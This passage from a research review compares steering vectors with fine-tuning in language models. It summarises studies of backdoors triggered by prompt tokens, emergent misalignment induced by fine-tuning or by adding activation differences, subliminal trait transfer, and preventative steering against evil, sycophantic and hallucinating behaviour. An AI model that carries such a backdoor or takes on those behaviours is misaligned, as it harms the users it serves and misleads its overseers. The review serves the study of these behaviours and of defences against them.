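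The poor results for LoFiT and JoLA in the largest model come mostly from Winogrande, where they scored 48.7 and 50.3 while the fixed vectors scored 86.6. Without Winogrande, both are about 3.2 points behind full fine-tuning, and the fixed vectors are 1.7 behind. LoFiT probably failed to train on Winogrande, since a limit on what it can express is unlikely to explain a 38-point gap. A layer's output matrix turns a constant added to its heads into a constant added to the residual stream, so applying LoFiT to all heads amounts to adding one fixed vector per layer, before the MLP instead of after it.

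### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Benchmarks whose questions have one right answer measure little about how a model writes, so Adila and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B for three passes on about 52,000 instructions with example answers. They then had its replies to 805 new instructions compared with GPT-4 Turbo's. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model wins, corrected for the length of its replies.

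| Method | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 11.49 | 0.51 |
| Non-linear adapter, rank 16 | 11.34 | 0.48 |
| Linear adapter, rank 16 | 11.00 | 0.53 |
| ReFT at all layers, rank 16 | 10.96 | 0.43 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10.52 | 0.48 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 9.59 | 0.40 |

The 0.15-point gap between full fine-tuning and the non-linear adapter is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The non-linear adapter leads the better LoRA by 0.82 points, only slightly more than the standard error of that difference (about 0.7 if the two scores' errors are independent). ReFT did practically as well as the linear adapter here, so the linear adapter's large advantage on the six tasks did not carry over to written replies.

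With reinforcement learning, the adapter did better than LoRA. Adila and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on GSM8K with GRPO, trying 12 learning rates and averaging over three random seeds. The non-linear adapter reached 84.7%, the linear one 84.3% and LoRA 81.5%. They did not run full fine-tuning for comparison. The model scored only 10.2% before training, which is suspiciously low for a reasoning model, so some of the gain may have come from learning to finish its answer within the length limit or use the expected format.

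### Trained vectors for mathematical reasoning

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, the researchers trained fixed vectors by reinforcement learning on a larger scale. They trained one vector per layer, a rank-4 LoRA and all the weights, each with a reward of 1 if the model put a correct answer inside a box and 0 otherwise. They used four models and two sets of problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and sampled eight answers to every test question. These are the results when the training and test problems came from the same set:

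| Problems | Model | Untrained | One vector per layer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| MATH | Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
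| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors recovered between 80% and 100% of full fine-tuning's gain in seven of the eight rows and exceeded it in the eighth, where LoRA beat full fine-tuning by even more. The researchers suggest that training fewer parameters protects against overfitting. They also say they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so they may have run full fine-tuning with poor settings.

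LoRA beat the fixed vectors in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, counting the tests on the other problem set. On average, the vectors scored 1.5 points below full fine-tuning and LoRA scored 0.7 points above it. LoRA may do better because its shift varies with the activation, which fits the pattern in Gemma on BoolQ, or because it has more trainable parameters. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

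The researchers take the results as evidence that the models could already reason and that training only amplified the ability. They state that this assumes a steering vector can strengthen existing features but cannot create new ones, but the table can't test that assumption. The untrained base models' near-zero scores also suggest that much of the gain is not in reasoning. A model that solves a problem but doesn't box its answer gets no reward, and a fixed vector could plausibly make it box its answers.

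### What a single trained vector changes

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, later studied the same kind of vector and found that at least some of the gain is this simple. They trained a vector at one layer at a time in Qwen 2.5 Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested each on six mathematics benchmarks. Vectors at most layers improved performance. In the Qwen model, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the untrained model and full training.

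No layers come after that vector, so it can only raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others. It raised the score of "To" the most, and nearly all of its effect was on the first word of the answer. Sinii and colleagues then left the vector out and added "To" to the end of each prompt. The untrained model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In the Llama model the equivalent word was "Step", and its effect was smaller.

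A vector added one layer earlier performed better and worked differently. Sinii and colleagues fed it into separate parts of the final layer to see which ones it acted through. In Qwen, it acted mostly through the MLP and hardly changed which earlier tokens the model attended to. Besides "To", it made the model more likely to write words about procedure, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and the symbols that open a comment in Python code.

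The performance of these vectors also depended fairly strongly on their direction. At layers 14 and 15 of the Qwen model, Sinii and colleagues trained further vectors that had to be at right angles to the original one. Neither matched its performance, although different directions can sometimes have the same effect on an output. A contrast vector pointing in a different direction would probably do worse too.

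The trained vectors often kept working in other models of the same family. Vectors trained in the base version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain that its own vectors gave. Transfer was not reliable, however, and vectors from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made the instruction-tuned model of that size worse. The successful transfers still support one assumption behind combining the methods, that further training can leave a useful direction mostly intact.

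### Equal accuracy and equal probabilities

All these scores meet the weakest of the three standards for an equal output shift. In the small Llama model, full fine-tuning got 88.2% of the BoolQ questions right and the adapter got 86.2%. With these averages, the two models must have disagreed on at least 2% of the questions, and could have disagreed on as many as 25.6% if they never got the same question wrong.

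Two models could give the same answer to every question and still assign different probabilities. For example, several of the single-layer vectors for reasoning matched a full set of vectors at every layer when the model always took its most probable next token, but none did when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Sinii and colleagues suggest that a single vector acts on the right mechanism but doesn't make the model certain enough.

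Suppose a solution depends on ten choices of token, and one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 each time while another gives it 0.99. Both models solve the problem if they always take the most probable token. If they sample, the first succeeds about 35% of the time and the second about 90%.

KL divergence measures such differences directly. For a fine-tuned model with probabilities $P$ and a steered model with probabilities $Q$, it is

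$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

If the fine-tuned model gives "A" a probability of 0.99 and the steered model gives it 0.6, both answer "A" and the divergence is 0.46.

Adila and Cooper found in 2025 that, by this measure, the best linear approximation to the oracle shift was often slightly farther from the fine-tuned model than ReFT was. This is surprising because they fitted the approximation to the fine-tuned model's activations, but trained ReFT only on the training data.

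The likely reason is that a good fit to activations doesn't guarantee a good fit to outputs. A linear fit treats an error of a given size the same in every direction, but later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. ReFT trains on the output loss, so it takes these differences into account. Two linear adapters, found in different ways, failed to match a fine-tuned model's probabilities, but this doesn't prove that every linear adapter would fail.

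Adila and Cooper responded by trying non-linear adapters. Linear adapters did better in models of about 1 billion parameters, but non-linear ones usually did better at 4 billion, with Winogrande a notable exception. The 2026 paper used Winogrande to test whether linear adapters are enough, though the earlier results on that task were the most favourable to them. Linear adapters may therefore do worse on other tasks than that test suggests. Adila and colleagues say they report mainly accuracy and parameter counts, and the newer adapters' high scores don't measure how closely the adapted models' probabilities matched those of a fine-tuned model.

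### Trained vectors against contrast vectors

None of these experiments includes a contrast vector. To learn what training by gradient contributes, researchers have to use the same kind of activation change and vary how they find it.

*AxBench* does this for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models must include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions, and another model judges each answer on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that add a single vector, a vector trained by gradient steered much better than the difference between average activations, although that difference was among the best ways of detecting whether a text contained the concept. A direction can therefore detect a concept well but steer poorly, which fits the distinction between displacement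 and sensitivity.

In the image generators studied by Meral and colleagues, fitted vectors also recovered far more of the training gain than averaged ones. Neither result is directly about CAA. The averages in *AxBench* come from texts with and without a concept, rather than from paired answers to the same question as in CAA. A concept such as a place or a programming term is also a different kind of target from sycophancy.

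Xu and colleagues found that stronger changes also make the text worse, which complicates any such comparison. A fair test would apply a trained vector and a contrast vector at several strengths and compare how much of the behaviour each produces at the same text quality.

In their survey, Ostermann and colleagues rate vectors found by optimisation above difference vectors for generalisation, but below them for efficiency with data and computing power. A developer with a few hundred questions and five minutes might reasonably prefer a difference vector, even if a trained one would eventually do better.

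On this evidence, a change to activations can come close to fine-tuning's accuracy when it is trained on the same loss, and a plain difference of averages usually works less well. Turner's argument, however, was about what steering can still add once the loss is close to zero. Trained vectors cannot test that, because their gradient shrinks with the error just as the weights' gradient does. The experiments on the six tasks also stopped after one pass through the data, or three for GSM8K, and their accuracies suggest that most of the models still had plenty to learn.

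Researchers could also run the earlier convergence test on a model with one trained vector per layer, recomputing the contrast vector after training. If adding the recomputed vector still shifted written answers towards the behaviour, it would contain something that training on the loss had not captured, even though both changes were vectors added in the same place.

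## What fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations

A trained steering vector can nearly match fine-tuning's accuracy even if fine-tuning doesn't itself work by adding a vector. To test whether it does, researchers run the fine-tuned and original models on the same text and compare their activations. If the activations differ by nearly the same vector at every token, the changes to the weights have about the same effect as adding a steering vector.

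### A LoRA that pushes along one line

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such a vector in Gemma 3 12B. They chose tasks whose training examples never state what the model is meant to learn. In the risk task, the model learns to pick the risky option in invented scenarios where neither option is labelled as risky, and is then tested on whether it describes itself as a risk-taker. In the city task, it learns distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities and must then give the city's real name. In the function task, it predicts the outputs of a function with a random six-letter name and must then describe the function.

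The experiments used rank-64 LoRAs, trained either on the MLPs of every layer or on the MLP output matrix of a single layer. The best single-layer LoRA did at least as well as the all-layer LoRA on all three tasks. On the city and function tasks, the model with the all-layer LoRA could barely answer the test questions, probably because it had overfitted to the training set.

At each token, a single-layer LoRA adds a vector to the MLP's output, and at rank 64 these vectors could spread over 64 dimensions. Wang and colleagues collected them at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then computed the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Its absolute value was almost always close to 1, so nearly all the vectors lay close to a single line,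 even those from the unrelated passage.

However, the absolute value of cosine similarity ignores both sign and length. A LoRA that caused a large shift at one token, a small one at the next and a reversed one at a third would score just as high. The measurement therefore shows that the shifts lie along a single direction, but not that the LoRA adds the same vector at every token.

Extracting a fixed vector from the LoRA tests whether the varying strength of its push matters. One version of the vector was the average of the LoRA's outputs after scaling each to unit length, and another was their first principal component, the main direction along which they lie. Both were scaled to match the LoRA's average push in that direction. On the function task, these vectors matched the LoRA at early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well.

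Vectors trained from scratch did better, equalling or beating the LoRAs on all three tasks. Part of this success may come from where the vectors were added. In the city and function tasks, the researchers added the vector only to the codename's tokens, so the setup already specified which words the concept belonged to.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents concepts such as risk-taking and uses these representations in many of its later computations, and that both kinds of training produce a vector that activates them. As a check, they converted the extracted vectors directly into token scores. For a model trained to choose safe options, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduction" in other languages. The city and function vectors did not produce readable tokens like these.

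### Different vectors with the same effect

The obvious contrast vector for the city task is the average activation at "London" minus the activation at "City 12345". Such vectors also worked well at early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with them. Trained vectors for the same function also had low similarity with one another when only the random seed differed. Vectors in largely different directions can therefore have the same effect on an answer, so low similarity is weak evidence that two vectors do different things.

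The starting point may explain some of the difference between seeds. Each vector began as a random vector of length 1, and training had no weight decay to shrink the parts that served no purpose. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so if training added the same useful vector, also of length 1, to every random start, two finished vectors would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with each other and 0.71 with the useful vector. Starting from zero would remove this effect.

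This freedom has limits. In the reasoning experiments by Sinii and colleagues, vectors forced to be at right angles to the original performed worse. The contrast vectors in the city task also differ from those in CAA, because they compare two names for a thing rather than two answers to a question.

### A fixed vector with a conditional effect

Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, a behaviour known as a backdoor. A fixed vector, added to the last token of every prompt, reached nearly 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, even though a backdoor seems to need a change that depends on the input.

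Attention could make this possible. The vector changes the query at the last token by $\delta q$, which adds $\delta q \cdot k_j$ to the attention score of each token $j$. Suppose this term is 4 for the trigger token and 0 for all others. In a prompt of ten tokens with equal scores, the trigger's weight rises from 0.10 to

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 9} \approx 0.86$$

and the last token takes in mostly what the trigger token carries. If that includes a push towards risk, the model takes the risk. Without a trigger, all ten weights stay at 0.10.

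To test this explanation, the researchers restored the original model's queries at the last token while leaving the vector in place. The trigger stopped working when they did this in every layer, though they call this evidence preliminary. Neither the vector nor the LoRA taught the model to report that it had a backdoor, so the task can't show whether this kind of generalisation needs more than a vector.

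### Traces of narrow training on unrelated text

The Trafalgar passage suggests that fine-tuning can change activations on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). Other researchers had built many of these models to study particular behaviours. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Others gave bad advice, played a game with a secret word or showed a preference for cats.

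The method takes 10,000 samples of ordinary text and runs both models on the first five tokens of each. At the middle layer, it averages the difference for each position $j$ separately:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \big[\, h_j^{\text{FT}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x) \,\big]$$

This difference is an average shift in activations, measured on text not used in the fine-tuning. The researchers interpret it with Patchscope, a technique that gives a model a prompt of repeated words, such as "cat → cat". They insert the scaled difference at the last position and record which tokens the model predicts. For the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, the average share of the top 20 tokens that were relevant to the training topic ranged from 20% to 80% across model types.

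Researchers added the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests, and its answers came to resemble the fine-tuning data. This amplifies a change the fine-tuned model already contains, so it doesn't show that adding the same vector to the original model would make it behave like the fine-tuned one.

To measure how much the differences reveal, Minder and colleagues had GPT-5 guess what each model had been trained on. One version of this investigator received the Patchscope tokens and steered answers and could send five prompts to both models. Another received only ordinary answers but could send 50 prompts. A second language model, given the correct answers, graded the guesses from 1 to 5.

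| What the investigator had | Found the broad topic (grade 2 or more) | Found specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Nearly all the broad topics were therefore readable from a handful of average vectors, but most of the details were not.

### Why narrow data favour a constant shift

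Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the loss on all of them. Such a push is easy to learn because the shared part of the gradient accumulates across examples. If each of 10,000 examples contributes a gradient with a shared component of length 0.1 and a random component of length 1, the shared components add up to 1,000, while the random ones mostly cancel and add up to about 100.

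They tested this explanation by removing the shift along $\bar{\delta}$ and leaving the rest of the fine-tuned activation alone:

$$\tilde{h} = h^{\text{FT}} - \frac{\bar{\delta} \cdot (h^{\text{FT}} - h^{\text{base}})}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}\,\bar{\delta}$$

Replacing this direction raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping the models on that data. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the models had overfitted. It rose slightly in the Gemma model, but replacing other directions raised it by about as much, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of this particular direction.

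Mixing other text into the training data weakens the traces, because a constant push towards cakes raises the loss on text about anything else. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents reduced the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. In the Llama model, the one-to-ten mix removed the trace but also made the model learn the false facts less well.

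The behaviour can persist even when the trace fades. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, the average shift in activations became harder to read. The models still gave misaligned answers to other questions, in some cases only slightly less often. Either the remaining shift was enough to cause the behaviour, or the behaviour depended partly on changes that the average doesn't capture.

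CAA's A/B questions are also narrow in this sense, since every question in a set concerns the same behaviour. The target answer is "A" as often as "B", so a constant push towards "A" would not lower the loss, but a constant push towards agreeing with the user could. Fine-tuning on these questions may therefore resemble adding a steering vector more than fine-tuning usually does. Comparing the Llama 2 models' activations before and after training would show whether they shifted by a roughly constant amount in one direction, and whether that direction matched the CAA vector.

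### Moving the difference into the original model

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, went further by adding the average difference to the original model. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data to behave harmfully in unrelated areas. The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B with a LoRA to write insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests. They averaged the differences in activations over each prompt's tokens and then over prompts, and added the result at three times its measured size.

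The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, which cover areas such as disinformation, malware and illegal goods. The original model almost never did. Steering with vectors from models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice also raised the rate of harmful answers. So adding a direction extracted from a narrowly fine-tuned model can produce broadly harmful behaviour without the fine-tuned weights.

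Overall, the steered model gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned one, but this was true in only about half of the categories. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment. The comparison doesn't show this in general, because a multiplier of 3 exaggerates the average change that fine-tuning made. Adding the vectors at several layers also applies part of the change more than once, since each layer's difference includes shifts carried forward from earlier layers. At still higher strengths, the steered model's text became incoherent and the rate of coherent harmful answers fell.

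The fine-tuned model also inserted more unrequested code into its harmful answers than the steered model did, and it refused some requests that the steered model answered. By the stricter standards for calling two output shifts equal, the steering vector did not reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trait one such vector carries. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait writes unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on that text picks up the trait. Their teacher had a system prompt telling it, for example, to love cats. They computed one vector from the effect of that prompt on the teacher's activations, and another from the effect of fine-tuning on the student's.

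The two vectors became steadily more similar during training. For students trained on numbers from an ordinary model, the similarity stayed at about 0.1. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it express the trait more often. Restoring the original model's activation along that one direction removed more than half of the trait from the student. But in the Qwen model, neither test accounted for the whole effect on its preference for cats.

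Some of the resemblance to steering came from the teacher's prompt, which already acted much like a steering vector. Four of the 16 animals had vectors that could not steer the model at all, and students did not acquire a preference for any of those animals.

The trait transferred with Adam but not with plain SGD, although both reached a similarly low loss on the teacher's text. Blank and colleagues trace this to a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients, which dominate SGD's steps and outweigh the small, consistent push along the teacher's vector. Another group has reported that SGD also transfers the trait after tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this.

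Panickssery and colleagues used plain SGD when they compared fine-tuning with CAA, so their fine-tuned models could have learned the answer letters without fully learning a direction shared by all the questions. This disadvantage would be specific to their training settings, and it may not have mattered much, because A/B questions about a behaviour carry a far stronger signal of that behaviour than lists of numbers do.

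The studies' results differ on full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues found that when all weights could change, students learned the teacher's vector less strongly and less consistently, and no longer acquired the trait. Minder and colleagues found that full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA did. Their fine-tuning documents were openly about the topic, which may have made the constant shift useful to learn regardless of how many weights could change.

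### Tasks that one vector cannot capture

A model can probably already represent preferences such as loving cats and taking risks. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) looked at skills instead. In one task, Qwen 3.6 35B had to predict the outputs of a small, randomly weighted neural network that turns four integers into four others. No text in the model's original training could have described this function. In another task, the model had to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words.

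The experiments compared a LoRA with a single vector, both trained on labelled examples of each task. The vector was added to one layer at the last token of the prompt, after a search for the best layer and training settings. For the random network, the score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain. The LoRA scored 0.92, the vector 0.39 and a simple linear formula 0.27. In letter counting, accuracy rose from 27.3% before training to 95.2% with the LoRA and 48.8% with the vector.

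These gaps are much larger than the gaps between trained vectors and fine-tuning on most tasks in earlier experiments. Adding vectors at every layer or at more tokens might narrow them. But computing a new function of four numbers requires treating each input differently, and adding the same vector every time can only help to the extent that the model's existing layers already do something useful with it.

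Dubiński and colleagues then compared the vector with a weaker fine-tuned model, a subliminal student trained only on the LoRA model's answers to unrelated prompts. This student scored about as well as the vector on ordinary inputs to the random network, so differences on other inputs are easier to interpret.

| Test | Single vector | Subliminal student |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, integers as in training | 0.39 | 0.38 |
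| Random network, 0.5 added to every input | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Random network, inputs written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Letter counting, 0 to 10 occurrences | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counting, 11 to 15 occurrences | 0.0% | 11.1% |

A negative $R^2$ means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average, so two models with equal scores on the training distribution performed quite differently just outside it. The training data differed as well as the method. The vector was trained directly on integer inputs, whereas the student never saw the task, and this may be part of why the vector generalised poorly.

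### What an average difference misses

Averaging the change in activations across inputs keeps only the part that the inputs share. If fine-tuning moves an activation by 3 on half of the inputs and by −3 on the other half, the mean difference is zero, even though the activation has changed on every input. A LoRA could produce this result if it always pushes activations along the same line, but forwards on some inputs and backwards on others.

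Averaging also hides rare changes. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's activations by 10 only when the text contains a trigger, which occurs in one text out of 1,000. The mean difference over ordinary text is 0.01, too small to notice among the noise. To find the change, an investigator would have to guess the trigger or compare the models on each input separately.

The result also depends on the text used for averaging. Minder and colleagues average over the opening tokens of unrelated text, which isolates changes that are present whatever the model reads. Cao and colleagues average over coding requests, so their vector can also include changes that occur only when the model reads such requests.

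### Broad post-training

Most developers fine-tune on far more varied data than documents about cakes. When Minder and colleagues compared three base models with the chat models made from them, they found no clear trace of this broader training. This result is less conclusive because they didn't have the developers' training data and used another chat dataset instead. The traces were faint in models adapted to food, medical or satellite images, whose training data were less uniform than the cake documents, but they sometimes still revealed the topic.

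Broad training can produce a small average shift and still leave the model's existing directions in place. Panickssery and colleagues computed CAA vectors in the Llama 2 base model and added them to the chat model. These vectors steered the chat model mainly in layers 10 to 15, and its own vectors also worked best within that range. Base-model vectors have had little effect on the chat model in other tests, so the transfer probably depends on the layer and the behaviour.

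One reason a steering vector might still work after fine-tuning is that the base and fine-tuned models share mechanisms. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies two groups of ten attention heads that affect whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives in to a user's wrong answer. The base model shares seven heads in the earlier group and nine in the later one. Post-training amplified the heads that carry the user's opinion but barely changed those that retrieve the answer. A vector that acts through existing heads could keep working after such a change, though its strength might need adjusting.

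Other evidence suggests that broad training changes how the layers work together. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) combines the early layers of one model with the late layers of another, using five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Swapping in the instruction-tuned late layers added 0.76 logits when the activations came from the base model's early layers, but 2.44 when they came from the instruction-tuned model's. These figures would be equal if the effects of the early and late layers simply added up. A vector that reproduced the instruction-tuned activations halfway through the base model would miss the extra effect of the instruction-tuned late layers, because the base model's late layers would still process those activations.

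In another test, the researchers trained models to give the same responses to either a familiar instruction or a made-up cue. The late layers depended more on their own model's earlier activations after training on the made-up cue, in both base models and all six random seeds. This fits the results on the random network, where the model also had to learn something it didn't already represent and a single vector fell far short.

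## Experiments that combine steering with training

When fine-tuning strengthens something a model already represents, such as a liking for risk, a steering vector may supply much of the same change. Adding the vector during training should then reduce how much the weights change. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to answer "A", which it already gives a probability of 0.8. The error that drives the weight changes then starts at 0.2. Adding a vector that widens the logit gap by 3.2 raises the probability to 0.99, so the error starts at 0.01 instead. A short run should therefore change the weights much less, and the model should behave much as it did before training once the developers remove the vector.

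Long training would gradually remove this protection. If training continued until the steered model gave "A" a probability of 0.9999, removing the vector would still leave a probability of 0.9975. The error also depends only on the output, so any vector that makes "A" more likely would reduce it, whatever parts of the model the vector works through. If the weights learn less, that is good evidence that the two methods change the same output, but weak evidence that they do so through the same internal mechanism.

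### Building a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied this idea to traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination in *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 Anthropic paper. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) build their vectors in the same way in *Shifting the Gradient*. Both teams prompt a model to answer questions in character, for instance as an evil assistant, and then in the opposite character. A second model discards replies that don't fit the assigned character. The researchers then run the model they want to steer on both sets of replies, average its activations over all the reply tokens in each set, and subtract one average from the other to get the vector $v$. Unlike a CAA vector, which comes from a single answer letter, $v$ comes from whole replies. These differ in wording, so $v$ can also pick up vocabulary and tone.

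### Reading behaviour from the shift

If fine-tuning works by moving activations along such a vector, the size of the move should predict the model's behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in a model trained to turn evil when a prompt contains a trigger. The further its activations lay along the evil vector, the more evil its replies were, and without the trigger both measures stayed near baseline. Some agreement is expected, because the activations came from the replies and so partly reflect what the model had already written.

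The shift in activations predicts behaviour less well when the models were trained in different ways. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on malicious advice, and its activations moved 5.7 units along the evil vector. When they added the vector during training and removed it afterwards, the activations moved 7.0 units in the opposite direction. When they used a prompt asking for evil behaviour instead of the vector, the activations moved 2.2 units along it. Yet these last two models had almost the same evil scores (33.3 and 31.6 out of 100), while the model trained without the vector or the prompt scored 91.7.

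*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, and measured the average shift in activations on 50 neutral prompts. Every pair of shifts had a positive cosine similarity, largely because all the shifts shared one direction that made up about half of each shift's length. Once that direction was removed, the shifts for opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits. Fine-tuning towards or against a trait therefore doesn't simply add or subtract the same steering vector.

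### Adding the vector during training

Chen and colleagues' method, preventative steering, adds $\epsilon v$ to the activations at each training step while the model learns from data that would normally teach it the trait, and removes the vector after training. Grant and colleagues applied the method at layer 20 while training a LoRA for three passes through the malicious advice. The evil score fell from 91.7 without the vector to 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

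A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil behaviour in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. These results count against a rival explanation, that the model learns to be evil only when it detects something unusual in its activations, because a random vector should then have worked too. Association still played some part. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt at testing, most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared.

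If the vector leaves the weights less to learn, it should also lower the loss on the training data, but it did so only at strengths up to 1. At a strength of 2, the average loss per token rose from 3.70 to 3.97, about as much as with a random vector, yet the model picked up far less of the trait. The evil prompts lowered the loss to 3.36, so this explanation fits the prompts better than the vector.

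Grant and colleagues found that strong vectors reverse the training signal instead of merely shrinking it. Without the vector, gradient descent pushed activations slightly towards the trait (a cosine of 0.012 with the evil vector), and with it, slightly away (−0.021). The two measurements are linked, because the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L} \cdot v$$

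where $t$ runs over token positions. Once a stronger vector raises the loss, training pushes back along $v$.

The answer-letter example illustrates this if "A" is correct in only 90% of the training examples. The vector has already raised the probability of "A" to 0.99, so training lowers it to 0.9 to match the data. Removing the vector then reduces the logit gap by 3.2, and the probability falls to 0.27, below the original 0.8.

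Real models also end up showing less of a trait than they did before training. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on ordinary medical answers and on answers the model had generated itself. Neither set teaches sycophancy or hallucination, but with the vector present during training, both traits fell from their normal levels to about zero. The self-generated answers are the stronger evidence because they gave the model nothing new to learn, so the change must have come from training to offset the vector. A bias of $-\epsilon v$ would offset it exactly, and with the vector removed, the model would behave as if steered away from the trait. This is good evidence that steering and fine-tuning share a mechanism, because training changed the weights in a way that opposes the steering vector.

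Other results from Grant and colleagues point to separate mechanisms. They fine-tuned the model for one pass without steering but altered the gradient along the evil vector at every layer. Forcing it to point away from the trait cut the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5, so this direction can affect what the model learns. But deleting the part of the gradient along the vector left the score at 89.6, so the model could evidently learn the trait almost as well in other ways.

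### What the vector leaves for the weights

A vector can supply a general tendency but not a list of facts. Chen and Arditi taught the same Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. They returned hallucination to its original level by either adding the hallucination vector during training or subtracting it when they ran the trained model.

| | Accuracy on the new facts |
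|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Vector added during training | 79% |
| Vector subtracted at run time | 37% |

The weights still learned most of the facts while the vector was present, which suggests that learning facts and becoming more likely to make things up are largely separate changes. The 14-point drop in accuracy shows that they are not entirely separate.

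Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for the same division in emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without an evil vector, and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers both to general questions and to questions like those in training.

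| Training data | General questions, no vector | General questions, vector | Trained domain, no vector | Trained domain, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

The vector removed about 97% of the misalignment on general questions, averaged over the four sets. On code, it did so without affecting the narrow behaviour, as one would expect if the broad and narrow changes were separate. On legal and security advice, it also blocked most of the narrow behaviour, so the broad and narrow changes seem to overlap there. Each figure comes from a single training run.

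The vector can also suppress behaviours unrelated to the trait. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious advice in capital letters, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 50.8% when they added the evil vector at a strength of 2.

### Where preventative steering fails

Hallucination is the hardest trait to suppress when the training data directly encourage it. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the vector lowered the hallucination score of Qwen 2.5 7B only from 99.3 to 86.0, and that of Qwen 3 4B from 99.2 to 98.5. In Qwen 3 4B, the gradient already pointed away from the hallucination vector before they added it, which suggests that the model was learning the trait by another route.

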